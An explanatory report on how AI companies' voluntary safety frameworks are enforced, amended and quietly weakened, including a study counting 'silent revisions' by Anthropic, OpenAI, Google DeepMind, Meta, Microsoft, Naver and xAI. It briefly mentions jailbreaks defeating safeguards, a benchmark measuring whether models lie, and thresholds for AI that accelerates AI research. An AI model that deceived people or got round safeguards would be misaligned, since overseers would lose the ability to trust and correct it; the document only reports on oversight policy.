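# Enforcing voluntary AI company safety commitments, and why companies can rewrite them

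## What AI companies have promised, and what enforcing a promise requires

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it will assess and manage catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Each contains commitments, which are statements that the company will or will not do something. For example, a company may commit to test a model for hacking ability before release, or to hold back a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

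These commitments began as voluntary, and most still are. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into law. California is one of them. Its Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Where no such law applies, the company that made the promise also interprets it, checks whether it has kept it, and can rewrite it.

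### From the White House to Paris

On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced the first joint set of voluntary commitments, made by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* lists eight items. The companies promised to "red-team" their models, which means attacking them on purpose to find dangerous behaviour, and to work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model, and to reward outsiders for reporting flaws. The other four items cover labels for AI-generated audio and images, public reports on what models can and cannot do, research on societal risks, and the use of AI on problems such as climate change and early cancer detection. Outside researchers have since scored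 the companies on how well they kept these promises.

The companies "intend" the list to stay in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force, but they named nobody to decide when a law meets that test. They also limited which models the list covers. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, quote a version that covers only models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", whereas the copy in the White House archive compares a new model with the company's own previous best. Under the first version, a company behind the industry frontier could release its strongest model ever, and none of the model-specific promises would apply to it.

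Ee and O'Brien also noticed a more basic gap. The companies promised to red-team their models but did not explain how the results would affect decisions to release them. A company could find something alarming, release the model anyway and still have kept its promise.

Sixteen companies agreed to close that gap at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Each would set thresholds at which the risk from a model becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it, and explain how it planned to keep risks below them. The companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds. Neither the White House list nor the later Paris text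 contains a commitment as strong.

Some frameworks were older than the Seoul pledge. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework that September, and OpenAI followed in December. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve companies with a framework by December 2025, when twenty had signed the pledge. On that count, at least eight signatories had not published the framework they had promised.

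The latest joint pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. Accounts of who signed it differ because the list kept changing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies and notes that the statement remains open to new endorsements. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries and nine companies. Japan and the United Kingdom were among the countries added, and Sakana AI was no longer listed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral appear on both lists. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes "verification"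 in the signatories' list of urgent priorities, but the Canadian copy does not.

In the Paris Call, developers promise to disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models. They also promise mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They qualify their promise to support outside testing twice in one sentence, with "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and then "as appropriate". The signatories agreed no shared limits on risk, but they made a new commitment to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. Such a standard would be a minimum standard, meaning a level of safety that someone outside the company sets and that the company's policy may not fall below. In countries whose authorities have neither set nor recognised a standard, companies have nothing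 to comply with yet.

### The parts of a framework

Most frameworks have a similar structure, and version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example. It starts with capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the company has promised stronger safeguards. OpenAI tracks three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI) and sets two thresholds in each. A model at the "High" threshold significantly widens an existing route to severe harm, while a model at "Critical" opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

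Evaluations test whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI runs automated tests and decides beforehand which scores should count as a warning. It can add slower "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI's own leaders then weighs the scores with everything else it knows and reaches what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment", so the scores alone don't decide the outcome.

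OpenAI may not release a High model until it has protections that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it must have suitable security controls while it develops the model. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the protections are sufficient, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees the leadership. The governance part of the framework consists of this chain of decisions and a channel for employees to report suspected violations.

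Thresholds and safeguards combine into if-then commitments, in which a company promises to act if a stated condition is met. For example, OpenAI is to "halt further development" if a model reaches its Critical threshold for cyber capability, until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A model reaches the threshold if, when equipped with tools, it can find and build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws that a software maker does not yet know about) across many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

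The last part is the amendment clause, which covers who may change the framework and how the company publishes the change. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in Anthropic's governance. Anthropic then publishes the new version by the day it takes effect and records the differences in a change log.

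All twelve frameworks in METR's tally provide for updates, but fewer specify when the company would stop. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development.

### One pledge, different thresholds

Under the Seoul text, each signatory promises to "set out thresholds", which it should define with input from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate". The text sets no common threshold and lists no dangers that every framework must cover.

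Two companies can therefore both comply while promising very different things. Meta and OpenAI both signed the Seoul commitments. In METR's December 2025 comparison, Meta's framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while OpenAI's also covered AI self-improvement. If each company trained a model that could fully automate AI research, OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Meta would have no obligation on that ground, because it had set no threshold for AI self-improvement. Both companies would still have kept their Seoul promises about thresholds.

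Companies also differ in how firmly they commit to the thresholds they set. xAI described thresholds, metrics and procedures that it "may utilize". Companies can also change the categories. In an April 2026 update to its framework announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) added another tier, the Tracked Capability Level, in some domains.

### What enforcement takes

Enforcing a promise means making a company keep it, or face consequences for breaking it, even against its will. This requires a duty specific enough that an outsider can tell whether the company has broken it. Someone must have standing, the legal right to bring a claim to court, and a way to establish the facts. The court or regulator must also be able to impose a sanction that the company would want to avoid.

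OpenAI's cyber commitment is a fair test of these four requirements because its condition may already have been met. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, then an upcoming model. OpenAI paused the internal Astra activities that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let others continue. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

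Careful readers could disagree about whether OpenAI kept its commitment or owed a full halt and made only a partial one. "Halt further development" is about as definite as these documents get, but the conditions attached to it are less definite. The trigger depends on what a model can do, and OpenAI had found only that it could not rule out the ability. The 2025 framework has no rule on whether such a finding triggers the halt. It does call for additional safeguards during the development of any model that OpenAI expects to reach Critical, and the August measures could be described as such safeguards. The halt also ends once OpenAI has specified controls that meet a standard OpenAI itself defines.

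OpenAI's framework gives nobody standing to enforce it. An employee can report a suspected violation inside the company, and the company investigates, but the document gives outsiders no right to complain to anyone. Standing has to come from law outside the document. California's Senate Bill 53 lets the state's Attorney General sue a large developer, without its consent, for failing to comply with the framework it has published under that law. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relied on the state's unfair competition and nuisance statutes, which exist independently of OpenAI's promises.

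OpenAI holds most of the relevant information. It runs the tests, decides whether a model warrants outside evaluation, and arranges that evaluation "when available and feasible". It promised to publish results for major deployments, with redactions where necessary, but not for every model still in training. The public learned about Astra in August because OpenAI chose to announce it. The company deserves credit for that, but the arrangement is weak because it depends on the company's choice to disclose. Anthropic goes somewhat further by commissioning a third party, roughly once a year, to review whether it followed the main procedural commitments in its policy. The review doesn't cover substantive outcomes, so a reviewer could confirm that the right people handled a risk assessment without judging whether the risk was acceptable.

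The only sanction in the framework is OpenAI's promise to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" on itself if it substantiates a violation. Where no statute adds a penalty, the risk to a company's reputation can still deter violations, as is often argued, but only if people find out about them. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, argue that Anthropic's former promise to pause raised the reputational stakes of deploying a model without adequate safeguards, since doing so would have drawn scrutiny from the public and possibly from regulators. Even so, they had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would actually pause.

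### Breaking a promise and replacing it

Anthropic withdrew that promise before having to test it. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) removed that language in version 3.0 of what it called its "voluntary framework". Some of the stronger safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic would follow only under certain conditions. Williams and Freund point out that the company lowered none of its existing protections, and that a footnote in the old policy contained an escape clause in case competitors did not match its safeguards.

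A company breaches a commitment when it acts against the version in force at the time. It revises a commitment when it replaces the text and acts under the new version. If Anthropic had trained a catastrophically dangerous model in January 2026 without the required measures, and without grounds for using the escape clause, it would have breached its commitment. The same conduct in March would not have breached that commitment, because Anthropic had replaced it by then, although the danger to others would have been the same. Replacing a voluntary policy is lawful unless a contract, a statute or some other outside rule forbids it. A company could still breach its own amendment clause, for example if Anthropic's management changed the policy without the board's approval, but that clause only governs the procedure for making changes and doesn't limit what the new policy says.

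Companies can also write an exception into a promise, which lets them change course without breaking or replacing it. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, find that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and stay more protective than the other developer.

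The Seoul signatories also allowed for revision. They say their "approaches", defined as those in paragraphs I to VIII, "may evolve" as long as they publicly explain why. Paragraph IV contains the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the thresholds. On a plain reading, a signatory may change even that promise if it gives a public explanation, and only three broadly worded outcomes are fixed.

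In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. In August 2026, when Astra may already have reached that level, it announced that it would "evolve" the framework to reflect the capabilities of future models. Anyone who wants to hold OpenAI to its promise to halt must establish which version applied on the day in question, because even a claimant with standing, full access to the facts and a willing judge could enforce only that version. Holding a company to its original commitment requires a rule that restricts amendments.

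## How a company changes its own safety policy

The people who control Anthropic's safety policy may change anything in it, including the amendment clause. Anthropic has published nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026.

### The steps of a revision

A revision starts with Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who puts the policy into practice. The officer may propose updates "as needed", so a revision does not have to wait for an incident or a scheduled review. The board then decides. It must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the revision clause gives the Trust no vote and has no procedure for handling its objections.

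The Trust has more say elsewhere in the policy. Anthropic needs its approval for the outside experts who review the company's Risk Reports, which are regular assessments of how dangerous its models are. The Trust must also sign off on any Risk Report in which a comparison with other developers' risks plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The Trust could therefore reject a particular reviewer, but the board could remove external review from the policy altogether after hearing the Trust's objection, because the clause on policy changes gives the Trust only a right to be heard. The Trust may still influence the board through its other powers.

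Anthropic must publish the new version of its safety policy by the day it takes effect and record what changed. The clause does not require a public draft, a comment period or a statement of reasons.

The July 2026 revision shows the process working well. Anthropic listed five changes and published a "redline", a copy of the policy with every edit marked, so an outsider could find each change. The revision both tightened and loosened the policy. Anthropic must now disclose every redaction in the public version of a Risk Report, but it only has to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic said some information had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

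Anthropic gave readers less help finding the changes in version 3.0, its largest revision so far. The changelog entry describes it as "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to a blog post, but the company published no redline. It's debatable whether a link fulfils a promise to record the differences. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy and also proposes revisions to it.

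### What companies publish when they revise

Companies differ widely in how much they explain their revisions. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions of twelve companies' frameworks and whatever each company published about its changes. The table covers five of these companies as of September 2026.

| Company | Numbered or dated versions | How the company explained its revisions |
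|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9, from September 2023 to July 2026 | Redlines for five, lists of changes for two, a blog post for one |
| OpenAI | 2, from December 2023 and April 2025 | A list of twelve changes |
| Google DeepMind | 4, from May 2024 to April 2026 | Blog posts for two, a list of changes for one |
| Meta | 2, from February 2025 and April 2026 | A list of changes in an appendix |
| xAI | 5, from February 2025 to June 2026 | No explanation for any of the four |

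These counts leave out changes that companies made without a new version number. Meta published version 1.1 of its framework in February 2025, and by late March it had replaced the file with a different text under the same label, without publishing a notice of the change. Among other edits, Meta had deleted the words "match or" from the description of which models the framework covers, so a model that only matched the most capable existing systems, without exceeding them, was no longer in scope.

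A company can also loosen its schedule for reviewing the policy. Microsoft used to promise an explicit discussion of possible improvements every six months, but in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months. Microsoft described the edit in its change log as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which doesn't show whether reviews will become more or less frequent.

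Nobody outside these companies has to approve a revision, but companies may have to disclose one. As Zhu notes, California requires a large developer to publish a materially modified framework, with a justification, within thirty days. Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Authority inside the companies is often unclear too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found it unclear who has the final decision, or a veto, over significant steps such as pausing development.

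### Anthropic's promise to pause, version by version

Anthropic's promise to pause changed in stages. The company based its early policy on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are graded sets of safeguards against misuse and theft. A more capable model required a higher level. In version 1.0, from September 2023, Anthropic wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new ..." whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe.

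Anthropic introduced version 2.0 in October 2024 as a "more flexible and nuanced approach" that maintained its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. But the new version changed what would happen if the safeguards weren't ready. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not implement immediately, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve faster or simpler measures, provided they gave the same level of assurance.

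Zhu classes this as a weakening that Anthropic did not identify in its changelog. That seems right about the general rule, but version 2.2 still contained a specific promise to stop training in certain circumstances. Neither changelog entry from 2025 presents that promise as new, so it probably dates from version 2.0.

Version 2.0 also widened the exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, which is far more likely than an extreme emergency. The company also extended the interval between its comprehensive evaluations from three months to six. It disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, and argued that a longer interval would prevent rushed, lower-quality testing.

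In March 2025, Anthropic released version 2.1, which added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Anthropic also dropped a promise to define the evaluations for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It disclosed the removal in the policy document's changelog. On its website, it described "minor updates" and mentioned the replacement commitment without saying that it had dropped the earlier one.

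By version 2.2, Anthropic's remaining promise to pause depended on a security standard. If a model in training reached the capabilities that called for stronger protection against theft, the company wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". On 14 May 2025, with that version, Anthropic narrowed the standard in what it announced as "a minor revision, amending a footnote". The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers the company's security had to withstand, and the revision extended this to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. A narrower standard is easier to implement, so the change also made a pause easier to avoid.

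Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 safeguards. The amendment process had therefore allowed the company to narrow the standard shortly before it had to meet it. Its stated reason for the change was that the biological and chemical threats it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Such people were more likely to get one through a universal "jailbreak", a trick that defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. That argument may be sound, and the dates do not prove that Anthropic would have failed the wider standard.

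In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic replaced the training pause with promises to delay development under conditions that depend on what its competitors are doing. One promise applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also removed a promise to delete model weights in some security situations.

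In its announcement, Anthropic said it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments" and did not use the word "pause". Zhu still counts the change as announced, because a reader would learn that Anthropic was loosening its unilateral commitments in general. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, was more direct in a blog post that Williams and Freund quote. He called the move away from implied commitments to pause the biggest change in the new version.

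Anthropic has since clarified that it may pause even when its policy does not require it to, and in version 3.4 it promises to "strongly consider" doing so. In November 2026, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), counted the pause among Anthropic's voluntary actions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The pause went further than the company had promised, but because it is voluntary, the company can end it whenever it likes.

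### Ways to weaken a commitment

Most weakenings are smaller than the loss of the pause, and some change only a word or two. Zhu compared successive versions commitment by commitment and quotes the text before and after. The examples below come largely from that comparison and illustrate each kind of change, but they don't show how common each kind is.

The simplest way for a company to change its safety policy is to delete a commitment. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to "maintain a list of capabilities" that might require safeguards stronger than its baseline but did not yet have a defined threshold. Version 3.0 omits this promise, and Anthropic's account of the revision does not identify the removal. This makes it a silent revision, which is a change to what a commitment requires that the company's own account does not identify.

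Companies can also leave a commitment in place but soften its verb. Google DeepMind once wrote that a model's safety case, a structured argument that its risks are acceptable, "will be updated through red-teaming". The later text says safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". Failing to update a safety case would have breached the old wording, but Google DeepMind can now decide that no update is necessary, which leaves outsiders with no clear breach to point to.

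Removing a number from a policy can be harder to notice. In version 2.0 of its policy, Google DeepMind set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, from September 2025, this became "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The 2x was only an example, but it gave outsiders a rough size to look for, and the dates gave them a fixed period to measure against. If progress had already sped up by 2025, the company could now choose a faster baseline and find less acceleration.

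Google DeepMind also changed the threshold in the same sentence from a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development to one that "has been used" to do so. A model capable of accelerating AI development no longer crosses the threshold until someone uses it that way. In its announcement, the company described its capability definitions as "sharpened".

xAI gave up a number too. In December 2025 its criterion for deploying a system was a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models lie. By June 2026 it had replaced that figure with a general test of whether each risk is acceptable, with a margin of security. One in two was a lenient limit, but anyone could compare it with a published score.

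Removing a named body from a safety policy makes it harder to check who made a decision. A journalist or regulator can ask whether a particular council met and what it decided. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three councils, but the later one refers to an "appropriate governance function", which could be almost any group of managers. OpenAI made a related change in 2025, when it dropped a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" to deepen the testing of its models. Version 2 of its framework has only a clause that leaves third-party evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. OpenAI did not mention this in its twelve-item list of changes.

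A company can also weaken a commitment by keeping it only as a recommendation. Anthropic's earlier policy called for security strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model's weights. Williams and Freund explain that in version 3.0, that level of security appears only among the industry-wide recommendations.

Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits from its safety policy to its compliance framework, a separate document that it publishes to meet its legal duties. Version 2.2 of the policy called for plans that included independent validation of risk assessments, sample-based audits of security controls, and periodic tests by "industry-renowned" experts. In the nearest equivalent in the framework, the company describes its controls as "regularly tested and independently reviewed". This wording is much less specific, but a company may face legal penalties for breaking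 a framework that it publishes under a statute. Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the framework's three earlier versions from the site that hosts it, leaving only its own summary of the changes, which makes the document's history difficult to check.

Anthropic has moved other material from the policy into its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that the company says are not hard commitments. Anthropic can change a goal without board approval under the policy, though it promises to try not to lower one simply because it cannot meet it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* contains the old text of goals that the company has completed or meaningfully changed. One called for an internal method of finding jailbreaks that would match or beat the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027, completed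 the goal on 6 October 2026 and took it off the Roadmap thirteen days later. Because the old text and target date remain public, readers can compare the result with the original goal.

Finally, a company can add a clause that lets it relax a commitment if a competitor behaves less safely. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with section 4.3 of version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival lacks comparable ones. It listed the addition as item 11 in its list of changes. Google DeepMind took a similar step that September, when it began to allow comparisons with competitors' risks in its deployment decisions.

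### Changing conduct without changing the text

The competitor clause in version 2 of OpenAI's framework is an exception that lets the company weaken its safeguards without changing the framework's text. Suppose a rival releases a model without any filters that gives amateurs real help with biological weapons, and OpenAI wants to loosen the filters on its own model, which has similar abilities. OpenAI confirms what the rival has done and concludes that looser filters would not meaningfully increase overall risk, since the dangerous help is already available. It then loosens its filters, acknowledges the change publicly, and keeps them somewhat stronger than the rival's.

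OpenAI makes every judgement in that sequence, including whether the rival's safeguards are comparable and how much additional risk is meaningful. It must stay more protective than the rival, but that minimum depends on what the rival does and is very low if the rival has no filters. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could allow standards to weaken collectively over time. The public acknowledgement is the most useful condition for outsiders because they learn from it that OpenAI has invoked the clause.

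Not every exception comes with such a notice. In a footnote to version 2, OpenAI says that a model derived from one below the High threshold, for example by fine-tuning or compression, will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. The word "ordinarily" lets OpenAI decide which cases are unusual. Zhu found no mention of this footnote in the company's list of changes.

In its 2025 framework, Meta wrote "we will not release the frontier AI externally" about models that reached its High risk threshold. In April 2026, it added an exception that allows it to deploy such a model if it has "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards withstand attack and reduce the risk to a moderate level or lower. Meta disclosed this in its change log as a move from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The old framework had also called for measures to reduce the risk to moderate levels, so the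 practical difference may be smaller than those labels suggest. Even so, Meta can now go from forbidding a model's release to permitting it when its view of the evidence changes.

Anthropic has broader flexibility under version 3.4. When it describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it promises either to keep its practice in line with the description or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". Suppose a September report describes a system for monitoring how employees use an internal model, and Anthropic scales the system back in October. Anthropic can keep its promise by disclosing this in its next report, which may come up to six months after the last. Under the policy, Anthropic also "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. The board doesn't have to approve the reduction as a policy change, and the policy's changelog won't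 list it.

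## The record of commitments weakened, missed and kept

When AI companies revised their safety frameworks, they weakened about three existing commitments for every one they strengthened, according to the first systematic count of such changes, which Zhu published in September 2026. The evidence on whether companies obey the version in force consists mostly of individual cases.

### How Zhu counted the changes

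Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, traced commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies, producing 710 entries. Zhu counted any statement in which a company takes on a practice as a commitment, even if it said only "may" rather than "must". For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for a counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the company had kept it, strengthened it, weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu then searched the newer version for commitments that weren't in the older one.

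The results include only material changes, meaning those that alter what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how firmly it binds the company, what the company discloses, or what must follow from a given result. If a company tightened a commitment in one respect and loosened it in another, Zhu coded the change as a weakening. This rule raises the share of changes coded as weakenings only slightly, from 70% without the 54 mixed cases to 75% with them.

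Zhu then compared each material change with whatever the company had published about the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. Zhu coded a change as announced if someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. A change was partly announced if the account named the commitment, or the group it belonged to, but not the direction, as in Microsoft's line about "adjusting the update cadence". Zhu coded all other changes as silent.

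The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. Zhu calculates it in two ways, depending on how one treats the partly announced changes:

Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI has revised its framework only once, in April 2025. Of the 41 commitments in the December 2023 version, it left nine materially unchanged, strengthened two, and weakened or removed 30. It also added ten new ones, which makes 42 material changes. OpenAI announced 18 of these, announced 14 only in part, giving readers a rough idea of where to look, and left ten out of its account. The strict rate is therefore (10 + 14) ÷ 42, or 57%, and the lenient rate, which excludes the partly announced changes from the numerator, is 10 ÷ 42, or 24%.

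### What the counts show

The table gives Zhu's figures for all twelve revisions. "Weakened" includes commitments that the company removed or moved elsewhere.

| Revision | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
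| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions, 2025–2026 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

The companies published accounts of eight of these revisions, which contained 392 material changes. By a strict count, 252 of the changes (64%) were silent or only partly announced. A lenient count gives 118 (30%). Longer accounts were not much more complete. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about its February 2026 revision but fully identified only 28 of the 86 changes. Companies that listed more separate items tended to omit less, although eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern.

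The pooled rates leave out two groups of revisions. xAI published no account of any of its 88 material changes, and counting them all as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71%. Zhu also excluded the five Anthropic revisions that came with a redline, because a marked-up copy shows every change and the rate of silent changes is therefore zero by definition. Including them would lower the pooled rates. As a check, Zhu traced one of these revisions, version 3.1, and found that the redline marked all five material changes, four of which weakened commitments. Without the redline, a reader of Anthropic's other notes would have missed two of the five or learned about them only in part.

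When companies revised their frameworks, they weakened 230 of the 536 commitments in the older versions (43%), left another 43% materially unchanged and strengthened 14%. Weakenings therefore made up 75% of the 306 material changes to existing commitments. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. If every addition counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up 48% of all material changes. That is probably too generous to the companies, because a new sentence about what a company "may" do also counts as an addition. Meta made 57 of the additions, and its 2026 revision looks much better if they count as strengthenings.

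Companies were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. Under the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision, for example, contained ten strengthenings and six weakenings. The company's account of the revision fully announced eight of the strengthenings and none of the weakenings.

The gap nearly disappears under the lenient measure, at 33% for weakenings and 30% for strengthenings. So companies mentioned the general subject of a change about as often when they weakened a commitment as when they strengthened one, but they were less likely to say which way it had moved when they weakened it. That is a milder failing than hiding the change altogether, but readers still have to work out for themselves that the commitment was weakened.

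California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before that date and 67% for the five after it. This increase doesn't show that the law made companies less open, because Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the later group, and the two companies in both groups had different results. Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. There was also little reason to expect the law to lower the rate, since a company can justify a revision without listing what it changed. Zhu therefore proposes requiring companies to list every change.

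### How far to trust the figures

Zhu was the only human coder. One of Anthropic's Claude language models coded the 710 entries first, then Zhu reviewed 244 of them individually and accepted the rest after a spot check. Claude models then repeated the coding three times, re-coded the disputed entries without seeing the earlier answers, and coded a separate sample of fifty. Their agreement shows that the rules are fairly easy to apply consistently, but not that an independent person would reach the same answers.

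There is a conflict of interest because Anthropic makes Claude and wrote the frameworks that account for 165 of the 392 changes in the pooled rates. However, the results show no apparent bias in Anthropic's favour. The models rated a higher share of Anthropic's changes as weakenings than the average, and excluding the company lowers the overall share from 75% to 67%.

Zhu measured agreement between coders with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the sample of fifty, two further Claude models scored at least 0.92 against Zhu's codes on whether a change was material and which way it went. On whether the company had announced the change, they scored only 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that the measure's inventor treats as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was announced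 or partly announced, a distinction the strict rate depends on.

The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed entries and moved dozens of changes from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The share of weakenings is therefore the most reliable of the main results. The finding that companies announce weakenings less openly is less reliable, because it depends on the code with the weakest agreement.

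Zhu studied only AI companies, so the figures don't show whether they explain revisions worse than companies in other industries do. Zhu also doesn't infer that anyone meant to conceal anything. The people who write a changelog may remember the improvements they pushed for and overlook the rest.

### How much the frameworks promise in the first place

Many commitments were vague to begin with, so weakening them matters less. Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored each of the twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and gave lower marks for "we may consider" than for "we will". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

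These are low marks against a deliberately demanding standard, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational, so their comparison between the companies is more useful. A company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest for governance, where the best provisions would score 75% and the median company scores 20%. Boards, risk officers and audits are familiar from other industries, so companies could adopt more of them without waiting for new research. Methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI are less developed, and even the best provisions in that area would score only 39%.

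A high score for a provision doesn't mean that the company can carry it out. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company with less capable models can easily write an ambitious policy, because it may never have to act on it. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a United Arab Emirates company that came third with 24%. Anthropic's leading score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which still included the promise to pause.

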